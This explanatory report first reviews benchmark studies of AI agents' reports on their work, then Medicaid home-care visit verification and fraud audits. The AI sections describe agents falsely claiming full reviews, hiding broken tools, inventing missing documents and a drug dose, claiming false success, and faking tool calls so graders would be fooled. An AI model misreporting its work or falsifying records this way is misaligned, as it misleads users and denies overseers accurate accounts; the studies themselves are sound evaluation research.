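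The tests covered twelve models current in mid-2026, including Claude 5 and GPT-5.6. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' software, as they would for a customer, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched, meaning that it never received any line unique to that file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports from these incomplete runs. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of them, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted the gap in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, which gives their headline figure of 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs.

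| Model | Runs with untouched files | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
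| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |

Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had never opened 46 of them. But Opus 5 reported accurately in one of its proof reviews, where it said that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

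### The coverage rule and the judge

OverclaimBench counts a review as complete if some text from every file reached the model, so the true share of incomplete reviews is higher than 67.9%. Agents received every unique line in only 19.3% of runs. In one proof review that counted as complete, GPT-5.6 Sol received 57% of the lines but told the user that it had read all 240 proofs.

The benchmark is strict in another respect, its treatment of files that an agent skips without saying so. A competent reviewer may reasonably skip some files, and whether leaving this out of the report is misleading depends on what the reader expects. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. The explicit claims are stronger evidence of misreporting than these omissions because the transcript directly contradicts those claims.

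The judge only had to compare the agent's report with the measured list of touched and untouched files. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report was an explicit overclaim or an omission, both of which count as misleading. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still make the same mistake eight times. It is also a Claude model judging other Claude models, so repeating the test with a different judge would be useful.

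The rates come from demanding reviews, and Smyth and colleagues warn against applying them to all agent work. They used large folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

### Splitting the work among subagents

An agent might leave fewer files unread if it divided the reading among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested three Claude 5 and three GPT-5.6 models on the same tasks in a further 1,200 runs. They required the agent to use subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the other half.

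With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each half, but the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty.

Delegation was still better for users overall, because misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% to 31% of all runs. The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% also compares different kinds of runs, because delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones. The reviews that remained incomplete may have had smaller gaps, or gaps that the main agent did not know its subagents had left.

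In both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to give misleading reports when they had left files unread.

### Unread files and missed defects

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stored and returned full card numbers, or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that skipped files but neither disclosed this nor claimed a full review missed 42%.

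Whether agents reported a defect depended on whether the relevant text had reached the model. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the lines needed to identify them, and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. An admission still helps because it tells the user that the review may have missed something.

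Even a complete transcript cannot show that the agent checked what it read. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified that it had checked the proof line by line.

### Tasks that the agent could not finish

An aide who finds the client's door locked cannot do the visit, unlike one who leaves half an hour early but could have stayed. The only honest report is that the visit did not happen. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents in this kind of situation in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* They wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, and put an obstacle in the way of each one.

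The tests covered 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 also served as the judge and read the task, the relevant document and the agent's final response. It accepted a report as honest if the agent disclosed the problem in any way, even by hinting that a file it had made up was synthetic.

| Obstacle | What the rate counts | Average of 11 models | Range |
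|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Agent answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file lacks the information needed | Agent answers without saying so | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Agent uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| There is no download tool | Agent does not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30% to 97.5% |
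| The document to download does not exist | Agent does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

In the last kind of task, the agents invented the missing document in 45% of runs on average, saved it under the requested name and did not disclose that they had made it up. The transcripts often show that the agent had not found the information it needed. In one case, an agent's search for a drug's dose returned "None", and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

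Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, which they define as a final report that makes the task look more successful than the transcript does, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. Smyth and colleagues use "misleading" in a similar sense, but their agents chose to stop reading, whereas here an outside obstacle prevented the work.

Some failures went unreported partly because of the instructions. Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which leaves little room to mention a broken tool. Without that requirement, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

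Telling the agents to be honest also helped, but it did not eliminate concealment. The researchers instructed the same three models not to guess or simulate results and to report any problem promptly. On file-reading tasks, the rate of concealment fell from 63.8% to 25% for the DeepSeek model, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM-4.5.

In conference slides for *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report testing a different remedy, a dedicated tool for reporting failure, somewhat like the reason codes in visit verification. With this tool, unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when there was no download tool.

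Obstructed tasks are easier to score because the agent's failure is indisputable. But they cannot show how often agents fall short on tasks without obstacles. The researcher decides how many obstacles to include, so a rate of 62.5% with a broken file reader does not measure how often file readers break. OverclaimBench measures both how often agents stop early and what they report afterwards, but only for long reviews. The two benchmarks also tested different generations of models, so the difference between their results does not establish a trend.

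### Success claims and the end state

For tasks that change a database, a checker can compare the agent's claim with the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this with existing runs from two public benchmarks. A "false success" is a run in which the agent claims to have completed the task but the end state shows it did not.

The larger set comes from tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated requests from customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. It contains 9,876 runs by eight models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and 616 of those failures (36% of failures and 6% of all runs) were false successes. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The Qwen model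 tended to reason that the action must have worked, without checking.

Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the closing message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" and did not admit failure. This rule could also flag an agent that truthfully reported one refund after getting another part of the task wrong. In 200 runs checked by hand, however, the rule agreed with the human label 91.5% of the time.

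False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. There, the simulated customer can also operate the device and see whether the problem is fixed. The lower rate fits the idea that an independent check discourages false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks had such a check, and it produced 15 false successes.

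The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. When they finish, they record a status of "success" or "fail", so there is no wording to interpret. The runs used much older models, from the GPT-4o generation of 2024. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a usable status. This figure excludes runs that stopped without a status and two types of agent that recorded "success" every time they finished.

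### How well model judges spotted false success

Companies often use one language model to judge another's work. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the customer-service runs. Each was scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

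No judge scored above 0.64, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple statistical program, trained on labelled runs to detect telling words and phrases, scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

Advani also reports a score of 0.54 for the best judge on AppWorld, against 0.95 for a trained program, but this does not show that the judges were poor. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, but Advani scored them on how well their answers separated agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. Because all the runs in that test had failed, a perfect judge would answer "no" with equal confidence every time and score 0.5.

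Another of Advani's comparisons has a similar problem. If each method flags the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, the trained program finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test and nearly half of those in the judge's test, so the judge could have found only about a fifth of them even if every run it flagged was a false success. The comparison of 0.64 with 0.83 does not have this problem, because AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

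Half of the runs the trained program flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. Its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. Advani recommends using it only to choose which runs a person should look at, and checking the end state directly when the stakes are high.

The OverclaimBench judge could do better because it had a list of the files the agent had opened. Advani's judges had to work out from the conversation what the agent had achieved, and even the task specification described only what should have happened.

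### Building software and controlling robots

In *AgentSWE* (October 2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other AI agents. The models included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. The researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with their transcripts, their finished products and the feedback they had received. These records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and in 3 of 19 reports on improving an existing one. They contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

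The 14% and 16% rates are shares of all the reports examined, including any on successful work. They do not count products that failed only in later tests. The new agents from 11 runs each scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples available during development but averaged 9.9 on new cases. A coding agent can therefore report truthfully that its product passed the examples, even if the product is of little use to the customer.

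The delivered agents also made false reports. In 13 of the 33 runs that extended an existing agent and delivered a result, the extended agent reported outcomes that its own logs or data contradicted. One was supposed to produce five kinds of output. It left four of them empty in every test but declared its work complete.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents that write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. The 25 tasks include stacking bowls and opening a microwave. An agent ends an attempt by stating whether it succeeded, and a hidden program checks the positions of the objects. Each agent made 75 attempts. The table shows how much the rate of false success claims depends on the denominator.

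| False success claims as a share of | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5, researchers' harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 3 of 75 (4%) | 13 of 75 (17%) | 11 of 75 (15%) |
| Failed attempts | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 38 (34%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |
| Failed attempts in which the agent made a claim | 3 of 17 (18%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| All claims of success | 3 of 57 (5%) | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |

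Opus 5 appears more honest in Claude Code when the rate is calculated over all failed attempts, but only because it more often ran out of time or tool calls there before making a claim. When it did make a claim about a failed attempt, it was wrong 48% of the time with either harness. The last row gives the chance that a report of success is false, so it is the most useful to someone who has just received one.

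Many of these false claims may be honest mistakes. The agent judges the result mainly from camera images and may not see that a bowl has slipped. This would not be overclaiming under Smyth and colleagues' definition, because nothing in the agent's context contradicts its claim.

### What each rate measures

| Study | Generation of models | What makes a report false | Denominator of the main rate |
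|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2024 to 2025 | It conceals an obstacle that stopped the work | All runs, every one obstructed |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Its wording claims success, but the end state is wrong | Failed runs |
| Advani, AppWorld | 2024 | Its status is "success", but the end state is wrong | Failed runs with a usable status |
| Smyth and colleagues | Mid-2026 | It claims a full review or hides a gap, but a file went unread | Incomplete runs |
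| Lyu and colleagues | Mid-2026 to September 2026 | It claims success, but the hidden check finds failure | Failed attempts |
| Wang and colleagues, coding agents | 2026 | It claims completion, but the agent's own records contradict it | Final reports |

The studies would not be comparable even if every result were given as a share of all runs, because that share depends partly on how often the agents failed. Misleading reports made up 55% of OverclaimBench runs, and false successes made up 6% of tau2-bench runs. But the OverclaimBench agents fell short in two-thirds of their runs, while the tau2-bench agents failed in fewer than a fifth of theirs and so had fewer chances to hide a failure.

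Rates of false reports among failed tasks come closer to measuring honesty, but they still depend on the kind of failure. An agent that receives an error message has evidence of the problem, while one that books the wrong flight may have none. These studies therefore can't show whether agents' reports have become more or less honest over time, which would require running the same tasks on successive generations of models. How often people receive false reports in everyday use is a separate question that depends on the work they give their agents.

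### The part that training may play

Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways in which training could produce false reports. In the first, the grader sees a convincing summary and cannot tell whether the agent did the work. A report that admits a gap may then score lower than one that hides it, which teaches the model to hide gaps. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports. A model that had learned only to claim the work was done would then earn the same reward as one that had learned to do the work first, and its false reports would not appear until it was given a long, tedious job.

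*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example of a reward that ignores honesty. The study looked at how to train small Qwen3 models on tasks written by an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra. In one task, the model had to deliver audio clips by an authorized route and report accurately on the delivery.

In two recorded attempts, the model tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the request. The model apologized for the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had "prepared and delivered" the clips. It later obtained permission and delivered the clips in both attempts, and both earned the full reward. The scoring program checked the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the final state of the data, but not what the model had told the user.

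The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score higher than the rest. Since the truthful and false attempts scored the same, training did not favour the truthful one. The example shows how a task that explicitly asks for an accurate report can fail to reward one, though it does not show that the model became less honest as a result.

After tracing o3's false claims to its graders, OpenAI trained its next models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never concealed that a document did not exist, but concealed a broken file reader in 62.5% of runs. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may have taught these models to admit some kinds of failure but not others. Nobody can tell how much it helped without testing versions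 of the same models that didn't receive it.

Letting graders read the transcript would give them better evidence, but it would also give the model a reason to falsify the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents expected a scoring program to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A grader would then need records that the agent cannot write, such as signed receipts.

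Huang and colleagues also describe a repaired scoring program for a different task, which requires a model to archive certain files before deleting them. An earlier version gave full credit to a model that made an extra, forbidden archive. The new version compares all the final files with the expected result and checks which actions the model took and in what order. A similar check on the audio task could have penalized trying to deliver without permission, but it would have penalized both attempts equally. To reward the truthful one, the program would also have to compare what the model told the user with what the tool had returned.

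## What audits and payment data show about fraud

Researchers can count an AI agent's false reports because they have a full record of each test run. Home care has no such record, so the evidence on fraud comes from payment totals, auditors' samples and court convictions.

These sources count three different things: fraud, in which someone knowingly deceives the payer; improper payments, which break a rule but don't always involve deceit; and missing verification, in which the state has no complete electronic record of a visit it paid for.

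Any of these can occur without the others. If an aide's phone dies and her agency forgets to enter the visit, verification is missing even though the aide bathed the client. If an aide checks in at the client's door and then sleeps in her car until checkout, the record is complete but the bill is fraudulent. If an agency sends an aide before her background check comes back, the payment is improper even if the visit is genuine and verified.

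### What Congress expected to save

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates for Congress how much bills would cost or save. In July 2016, CBO's *Helping Families in Mental Health Crisis Act of 2015* (2016) estimated that the EVV requirement in that bill, an earlier one than the Cures Act, would save the federal government $290 million from 2017 to 2026. That November, CBO's *Direct Spending And Revenue Effects For H.R. 34* (2016) gave the same total for the same requirement in the Cures Act, with savings rising from $11 million in 2019 to $52 million in 2026.

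These are small amounts for Medicaid, which spent about $13.3 billion on personal care in 2015, according to MACPAC. Using information from states and others, CBO expected EVV to reduce spending on personal care and home health care by less than 1% on average. It expected some states to save much more and others little or nothing, because the bill let them design their own systems.

The $290 million is the expected saving from the law, which is smaller than the expected saving from EVV itself. CBO estimated that EVV would cover about two-thirds of personal care spending, and less than a third of home health spending, even without the law, because some states had already started their own programmes. If a state spends $900 million a year on personal care and already uses EVV for $600 million of it, the law can affect only the remaining $300 million. A 1% saving would then be $3 million instead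 of $9 million.

CBO did not say how much of the saving would come from stopping fraud. Spending also falls when an agency stops rounding up its hours, or when it loses payment for a real visit because the record is incomplete. The saving counted the same in the federal budget whatever its source, and it almost exactly covered the $285 million cost of another provision, which paid for medical care for children and young people in psychiatric institutions.

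### A telephone pilot in Miami-Dade

Florida had tried telephone verification six years earlier in Miami-Dade County. From 2006 to 2009, the county accounted for about 90% of Florida's Medicaid spending on home health aide visits, according to Government Technology's *Voice Verification Technology Deployed to Prevent Abuse of Florida's Medicaid Services*. It had 19% of the state's Medicaid recipients but 55% of the state's home health providers.

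The pilot began on July 1, 2010. A nurse or aide called from the client's telephone at the start and end of each visit, entered a code and spoke a set message. Sandata's software compared the caller's voice with a stored recording. It also generated the claims and checked them against the care the state had authorized in advance.

Payments for home health visits then fell by half. *Phone Monitoring That Cut Miamidade Medicaid Fraud May Expand* (Hoyos, 2011) reports that the state paid 253 Miami-Dade providers $43.3 million in the financial year before the pilot and 201 providers $21.6 million in the pilot's first year. The average payment per provider also fell by more than a third.

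State officials did not credit the pilot with the whole fall. In a report to the governor and legislature, they wrote that their monitoring was already succeeding in 2009, partly because of on-site reviews and strict enforcement of the rules on advance authorization. They said that spending in the county had fallen by 35%, or more than $23 million, since the 2006–07 financial year. These figures imply a fall from about $66 million to about $43 million, the level in the year before the pilot, so this drop apparently happened before the pilot began. A 2009 state law had also allowed officials to raise standards for providers and impose new penalties.

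The pilot may well have contributed, since the earlier decline averaged only about 13% a year. But other enforcement was going on at the same time, and there was no comparison county to show what would have happened without the telephone system. Payment totals also don't show whether false visits stopped, or whether real visits went unpaid or clients no longer received them.

Officials expected a smaller effect in other Florida counties, where they estimated that extending the system might save about 10% of home health payments. That is still more than ten times the average that CBO later expected nationally. But CBO was forecasting for states with very different starting points, and few places are likely to have had billing like Miami-Dade's.

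### Colorado's unverified visits

HHS OIG's Colorado audit, published in July 2026, covered personal care from July 2023 to June 2024. The auditors started with 1.3 million claim lines worth $299 million. Each is one entry on a bill and may cover a single visit or many. The auditors drew a stratified random sample of 160 lines and compared each with the state's EVV records.

They found at least one verification problem in 91 of the 160 lines. Some lines had more than one:

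| Verification problem | Claim lines |
|---|---|
| The agency entered one or more visits by hand | 62 |
| One or more visits were not in the EVV system | 17 |
| The record gave no location | 16 |
| Nobody had reviewed a GPS flag | 16 |

After weighting the strata, HHS OIG estimated that 52% of all the lines had such a problem, with a 90% confidence interval of 45% to 60%.

The 52% estimate is a share of claim lines, not visits, and a single manual entry was enough to put a line with many visits among the 91. The estimate also depends on the auditors' view that manual entries and unreviewed GPS flags fall short of verification. Colorado did not share that view.

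Still, occasional dead batteries can't easily explain some of the records. The agency entered all 185 of one client's visit records in a year by hand. Another line covered 58 visits, all entered manually with the reason code for staff who forgot to clock in or out. Either bad habits or invented visits could have produced these records. The auditors warned that manual entries increase the risk of both inaccurate records and services that nobody provided, but they did not establish which had happened.

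Colorado denies claims that lack the necessary EVV records, but when one claim covers several dates, the state's payment system does not check that every date has a matching record before paying. On one claim line, an agency billed for 29 days of service but had EVV records for only six.

Records captured on the spot could be wrong too. On another line, an app recorded one aide at the client's home on five days in a row, but a different aide had signed the timesheets. The agency said the first aide had car trouble and the second had filled in for the week. If that is true, the client received her care, but the EVV system verified the wrong aide.

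### The money that HHS OIG wants back

HHS OIG recommended that Colorado return $8.1 million to the federal government. That sum does not come from the 91 lines with verification problems. It comes from a separate check of whether each of the 160 payments followed federal and state rules, in which 39 lines failed at least in part:

| Payment error | Claim lines |
|---|---|
| No complete record of an aide's background check | 23 |
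| More units billed than the timesheets supported | 14 |
| A rate higher than the state had approved | 8 |
| No care plan approved before the service | 4 |

From these errors, the auditors estimated that at least $15.7 million of the payments, about 5% of the total, were improper. The federal government paid roughly half of that amount. The auditors used the low end of a confidence interval, a method that gives a figure below the true amount 95% of the time.

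The auditors did not show that any of the four errors was a false visit. A missing background check is serious for a client who lets a stranger into her home, but it is not evidence that the aide failed to come.

The excess units look more like fraud, but wrong dates may explain the most extreme line. On that line, an agency billed for an average of 121 hours of care a day over eight days, while the timesheets for those days supported about five. The agency said that delays in renewing clients' eligibility had held up its billing from September 2023 to March 2024, and that it then billed for all the earlier care using March dates. The total of 969 hours is consistent with this explanation, since it averages about four and a half hours a day over those seven months. This doesn't prove that aides worked all those hours, and the claim broke the rules anyway because the dates were wrong.

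When Colorado matched claims to visits, it did not compare the number of units, so a claim for 24 times as many units as the timesheets supported could get through.

EVV data did help the auditors find the excessive rates. Colorado pays more for care in Denver County, and on eight lines the agency had charged the Denver rate although the client lived outside the county and the aide had checked in and out there. In one case, the visits took place in a county about 50 miles to the north. Here the location data supported the agency's claim that an aide had visited, but not the rate it charged.

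HHS OIG set aside a further $45.7 million in federal money, paid for self-directed care, for CMS to rule on. The timesheets for all 50 self-directed lines in the sample gave the date, hours and programme name but not the tasks, so it could not tell whether the aides had spent those hours on approved care. Including the state's share, the payments set aside total $89.1 million, or 30% of all payments under audit, but they have not yet been found improper.

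### Colorado's objections

Colorado disagreed with most of these findings. It argued that the sample was unrepresentative because a few clients and agencies accounted for many of the errors. One client had six of the faulty lines, and three agencies had 13 of the 14 lines with excess units. HHS OIG replied that it had chosen the sample by a valid random method, and that using the low end of the interval favoured the state. The errors Colorado named were also all in one stratum, so they did not affect the estimate for the rest of the claims.

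Colorado also objected to counting missing paperwork as money lost. The auditors had not identified a single aide who was barred from the programme or had a confirmed finding of abuse, and some of the missing records were more than ten years old. HHS OIG answered that federal guidance requires an agency to count a payment as an error when the documents are too incomplete to show whether it was proper. Both positions can be right, because the payments can be improper under federal rules even if a qualified aide provided all the care.

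On self-directed care, the state argued that no federal rule requires a timesheet to list tasks, and that CMS had approved its programme. HHS OIG relied on the general requirement for adequate supporting documents. CMS has the final say on both sums.

Colorado fully or partly agreed with six of the seven changes the auditors recommended to its EVV system. It rejected limits on manual entries, although it had acknowledged to the auditors that such entries should be the exception.

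### Similar faults in Kansas

HHS OIG's *Kansas's Implemented Electronic Visit Verification System Could Be Improved* (August 2024) was the first audit in the same series. Kansas had no procedure to stop agencies from billing for visits that its EVV system had not recorded. The system also did not compare the tasks an aide recorded with those in the client's care plan. HHS OIG recommended fixes but did not ask for any money back.

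Colorado called this difference in treatment "arbitrary and capricious". Colorado said the auditors had explained that Kansas pays for care through managed care plans, which made it hard to attach a sum to each faulty record, whereas Colorado pays care agencies directly. HHS OIG replied that each audit is independent of the others, and that in Colorado, too, it had responded to missing and manual visit records by making recommendations about procedures, not by demanding money. The two refunds, $8.1 million for Colorado and nothing for Kansas, therefore don't show which state has more fraud.

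Kansas accepted all four recommendations, and the federal tracker listed them as implemented in March 2026. One dealt with unnecessary flags. The Kansas system flagged an exception when an agency had not used the system's scheduling function, so HHS OIG advised the state either to require agencies to use it or to have the contractor remove the flag.

### New York's $14.5 billion

The largest figure for missing verification comes from New York. In November 2024, the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that the state had paid $14.5 billion for home care without the required electronic verification. *Electronic Visit Verification Compliance Signals Heightened Oversight*, published in Today's General Counsel, notes that the audit covered 26 months and more than $31 billion in payments, so a little under half of the money had no matching record. The comptroller blamed poor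 monitoring of the EVV data.

The $14.5 billion may include payments for visits that aides made but for which their agencies sent no record, or sent one that did not match the bill. It is therefore not an estimate of fraud, or even of spending on care that Medicaid should not have bought.

Some of the audit's narrower findings come closer to evidence of false billing. According to Newsday's *DiNapoli's audit questions billions of dollars in NY's home health care program*, New York paid $9.7 million for home care for people who were in the hospital at the time. In one case, a caregiver reported working from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and a second billed for the same client from 7:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. that day. An investigator would still need to rule out a wrong date or a client who was entitled to two aides.

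The $9.7 million is less than a tenth of 1% of the $14.5 billion, but fraud may have been more common than that. Hospital records can reveal a false visit only if the client was in hospital at the time, not if she was at home waiting for an aide who never came. The $14.5 billion is not an upper limit on fraud, because some of the payments with a matching record may also have been for false visits.

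The comptroller had a different concern about live-in caregivers, who received $1.8 billion over 15 months and were exempt from some of the verification rules. The health department had not checked that they lived with their clients. According to Newsday, the auditors said it was "uncertain" whether they qualified for the pay. Many of them may have been eligible.

Agencies still have reason to worry about poor records. *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*, an article from the law firm Rivkin Radler, warns that agencies can face demands to repay overpayments found through EVV data, and possibly liability under false claims laws, which allow triple damages.

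New York State (2026) defended its controls in an April letter to CMS, which had asked broad questions about fraud and waste in the state's Medicaid programme. The state said EVV was now compulsory for all services that require a home visit, and that two state agencies were using the data to find suspicious discrepancies. In 2025 it had also replaced more than 600 companies that administered self-directed care with a single company.

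The state pointed out that New York's improper payment rate was 1.43% in CMS's latest measurement, compared with 5.09% nationally. But that rate covers the state's whole Medicaid programme, so it doesn't show how much of the unmatched home care was genuine. According to the letter, the rate is also "not necessarily a measure of fraud or abuse".

New York also accused CMS of misusing figures. CMS had claimed that nearly 75% of the state's Medicaid beneficiaries received personal care in 2025, but the state says the share was about 6%. KFF has a related concern about spending data that CMS released in February 2026 to help people spot unusual billing. Personal care tops the list of procedures by spending, but a single personal care "procedure" can be anything from a visit of less than half an hour to a full day of care. By contrast, the data divide emergency department visits among several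 codes. High spending under one code can therefore reflect how the data are organized.

### Fewer convictions

Convictions measure fraud more directly, because prosecutors must prove it or obtain a guilty plea. Every state has a Medicaid fraud control unit that investigates care providers, and many of these units' cases have long involved personal care. MACPAC reports that convictions of personal care providers and aides rose by 33% between fiscal years 2012 and 2015, while spending on the service rose by 22%.

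The numbers were lower after EVV became mandatory. The table combines figures from KFF and HHS OIG's *Medicaid Fraud Control Units Annual Report* (2026).

| Financial year | Fraud convictions involving personal care aides | Share of the units' fraud convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2022, average | Well over 400 | 43% |
| 2024 | 298 | 36% |
| 2025 | 326 | 38% |

EVV might explain this by preventing or deterring fraud, but the units' total convictions, for all kinds of provider, fell too. They exceeded 1,500 in each year from 2016 to 2019 but fell to 1,017 in 2020, before EVV was compulsory in states with a one-year extension, such as Colorado. Convictions for abusing or neglecting patients, which EVV was not designed to catch, fell from about 410 in 2019 to about 245 in 2020. The pandemic is a likelier cause of the 2020 drop, because it disrupted both investigations and courts.

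Personal care's share of fraud convictions also fell, so its convictions dropped faster than those of other providers. EVV could therefore have had some effect. However, the number of personal care convictions has since been rising. There were 298 in 2024, slightly more than in 2023, according to Home Health Line's *HHS report examines hot targets in fraud investigations* (2025). The 2025 figure was 9% higher than the 2024 one.

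EVV's expected effect on the number of convictions is also unclear. Convictions should fall if EVV deters aides from inventing visits, but should rise if it gives investigators better evidence, even with no change in the amount of fraud. The count would also change if a unit had more staff or concentrated on a few large agencies instead of many individual aides.

The amounts the units recover are an even poorer guide. Criminal recoveries reached a ten-year high of $1.3 billion in 2025, but half of that came from one case against a consulting firm that had advised an opioid manufacturer on marketing.

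### The missing estimate of what EVV prevents

None of these audits, forecasts or conviction counts provides a credible estimate of how much fraud EVV has prevented. CBO's figure was a prediction, and Florida's officials did not separate the effect of their pilot from the effect of other enforcement. The auditors in Colorado, Kansas and New York examined how well the systems were working but did not compare the results with those from a time or place without EVV.

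HHS OIG's *Use of Electronic Visit Verification Data for Medicaid Personal Care Services* (2024) announces a national evaluation of how states use these tools, and KFF's *States’ Use of Program Integrity Tools in Medicaid Home Care* (2026) draws on a national survey of state home care programmes on the same subject. Knowing that a state analyses its EVV data would be useful, but it would not show that the analysis reduced fraud.

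Comparing total spending before and after EVV would be misleading. KFF reports that the number of people using Medicaid home care grew by more than 750,000 between 2019 and 2023, while states were introducing EVV, and that states also raised payment rates. Spending could have risen even if EVV had stopped a great deal of false billing.

Comparing states that adopted EVV early with those that waited for the federal deadline has a different problem, which is that the early states chose to adopt it. Some may have done so because they had unusually high fraud, which is why Florida picked Miami-Dade for its pilot. Others may have had better administrators, who would have reduced fraud even without EVV.

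States such as Ohio and Missouri are introducing hard edits gradually, which offers a better opportunity. Researchers could compare changes in billing for services already subject to hard edits with changes for similar services not yet subject to them.

They would also need a measure of false visits from outside the EVV system, such as calls to a random sample of clients soon after their visits, or unannounced checks like those in the attendance trials. Without that measure, a drop in payments after a hard edit could mean agencies had stopped billing for false visits or the state had stopped paying for real ones.

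## How false visits pass verification

An invented visit can pass electronic verification if its record is complete and matches the bill. The best evidence on how people produce such records comes from one care agency's data and from criminal cases.

### Unusual patterns at one agency

The preprint *Electronic Visit Verification as a Fraud Surveillance Instrument* (Wachira and Kiriama, 2026) analysed 15,172 visits by a single Massachusetts agency with 52 caregivers and 120 clients. The agency's services included skilled nursing. The records run from January 1 to May 20, 2026, before the state began denying claims without a matching visit.

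| Pattern | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| GPS flag | 12,683 | 83.6% |
| Not verified | 3,333 | 22.0% |
| Exactly eight minutes long | 1,992 | 13.1% |
| Check-in more than 10 km from the client's address | 1,410 | 9.3% |
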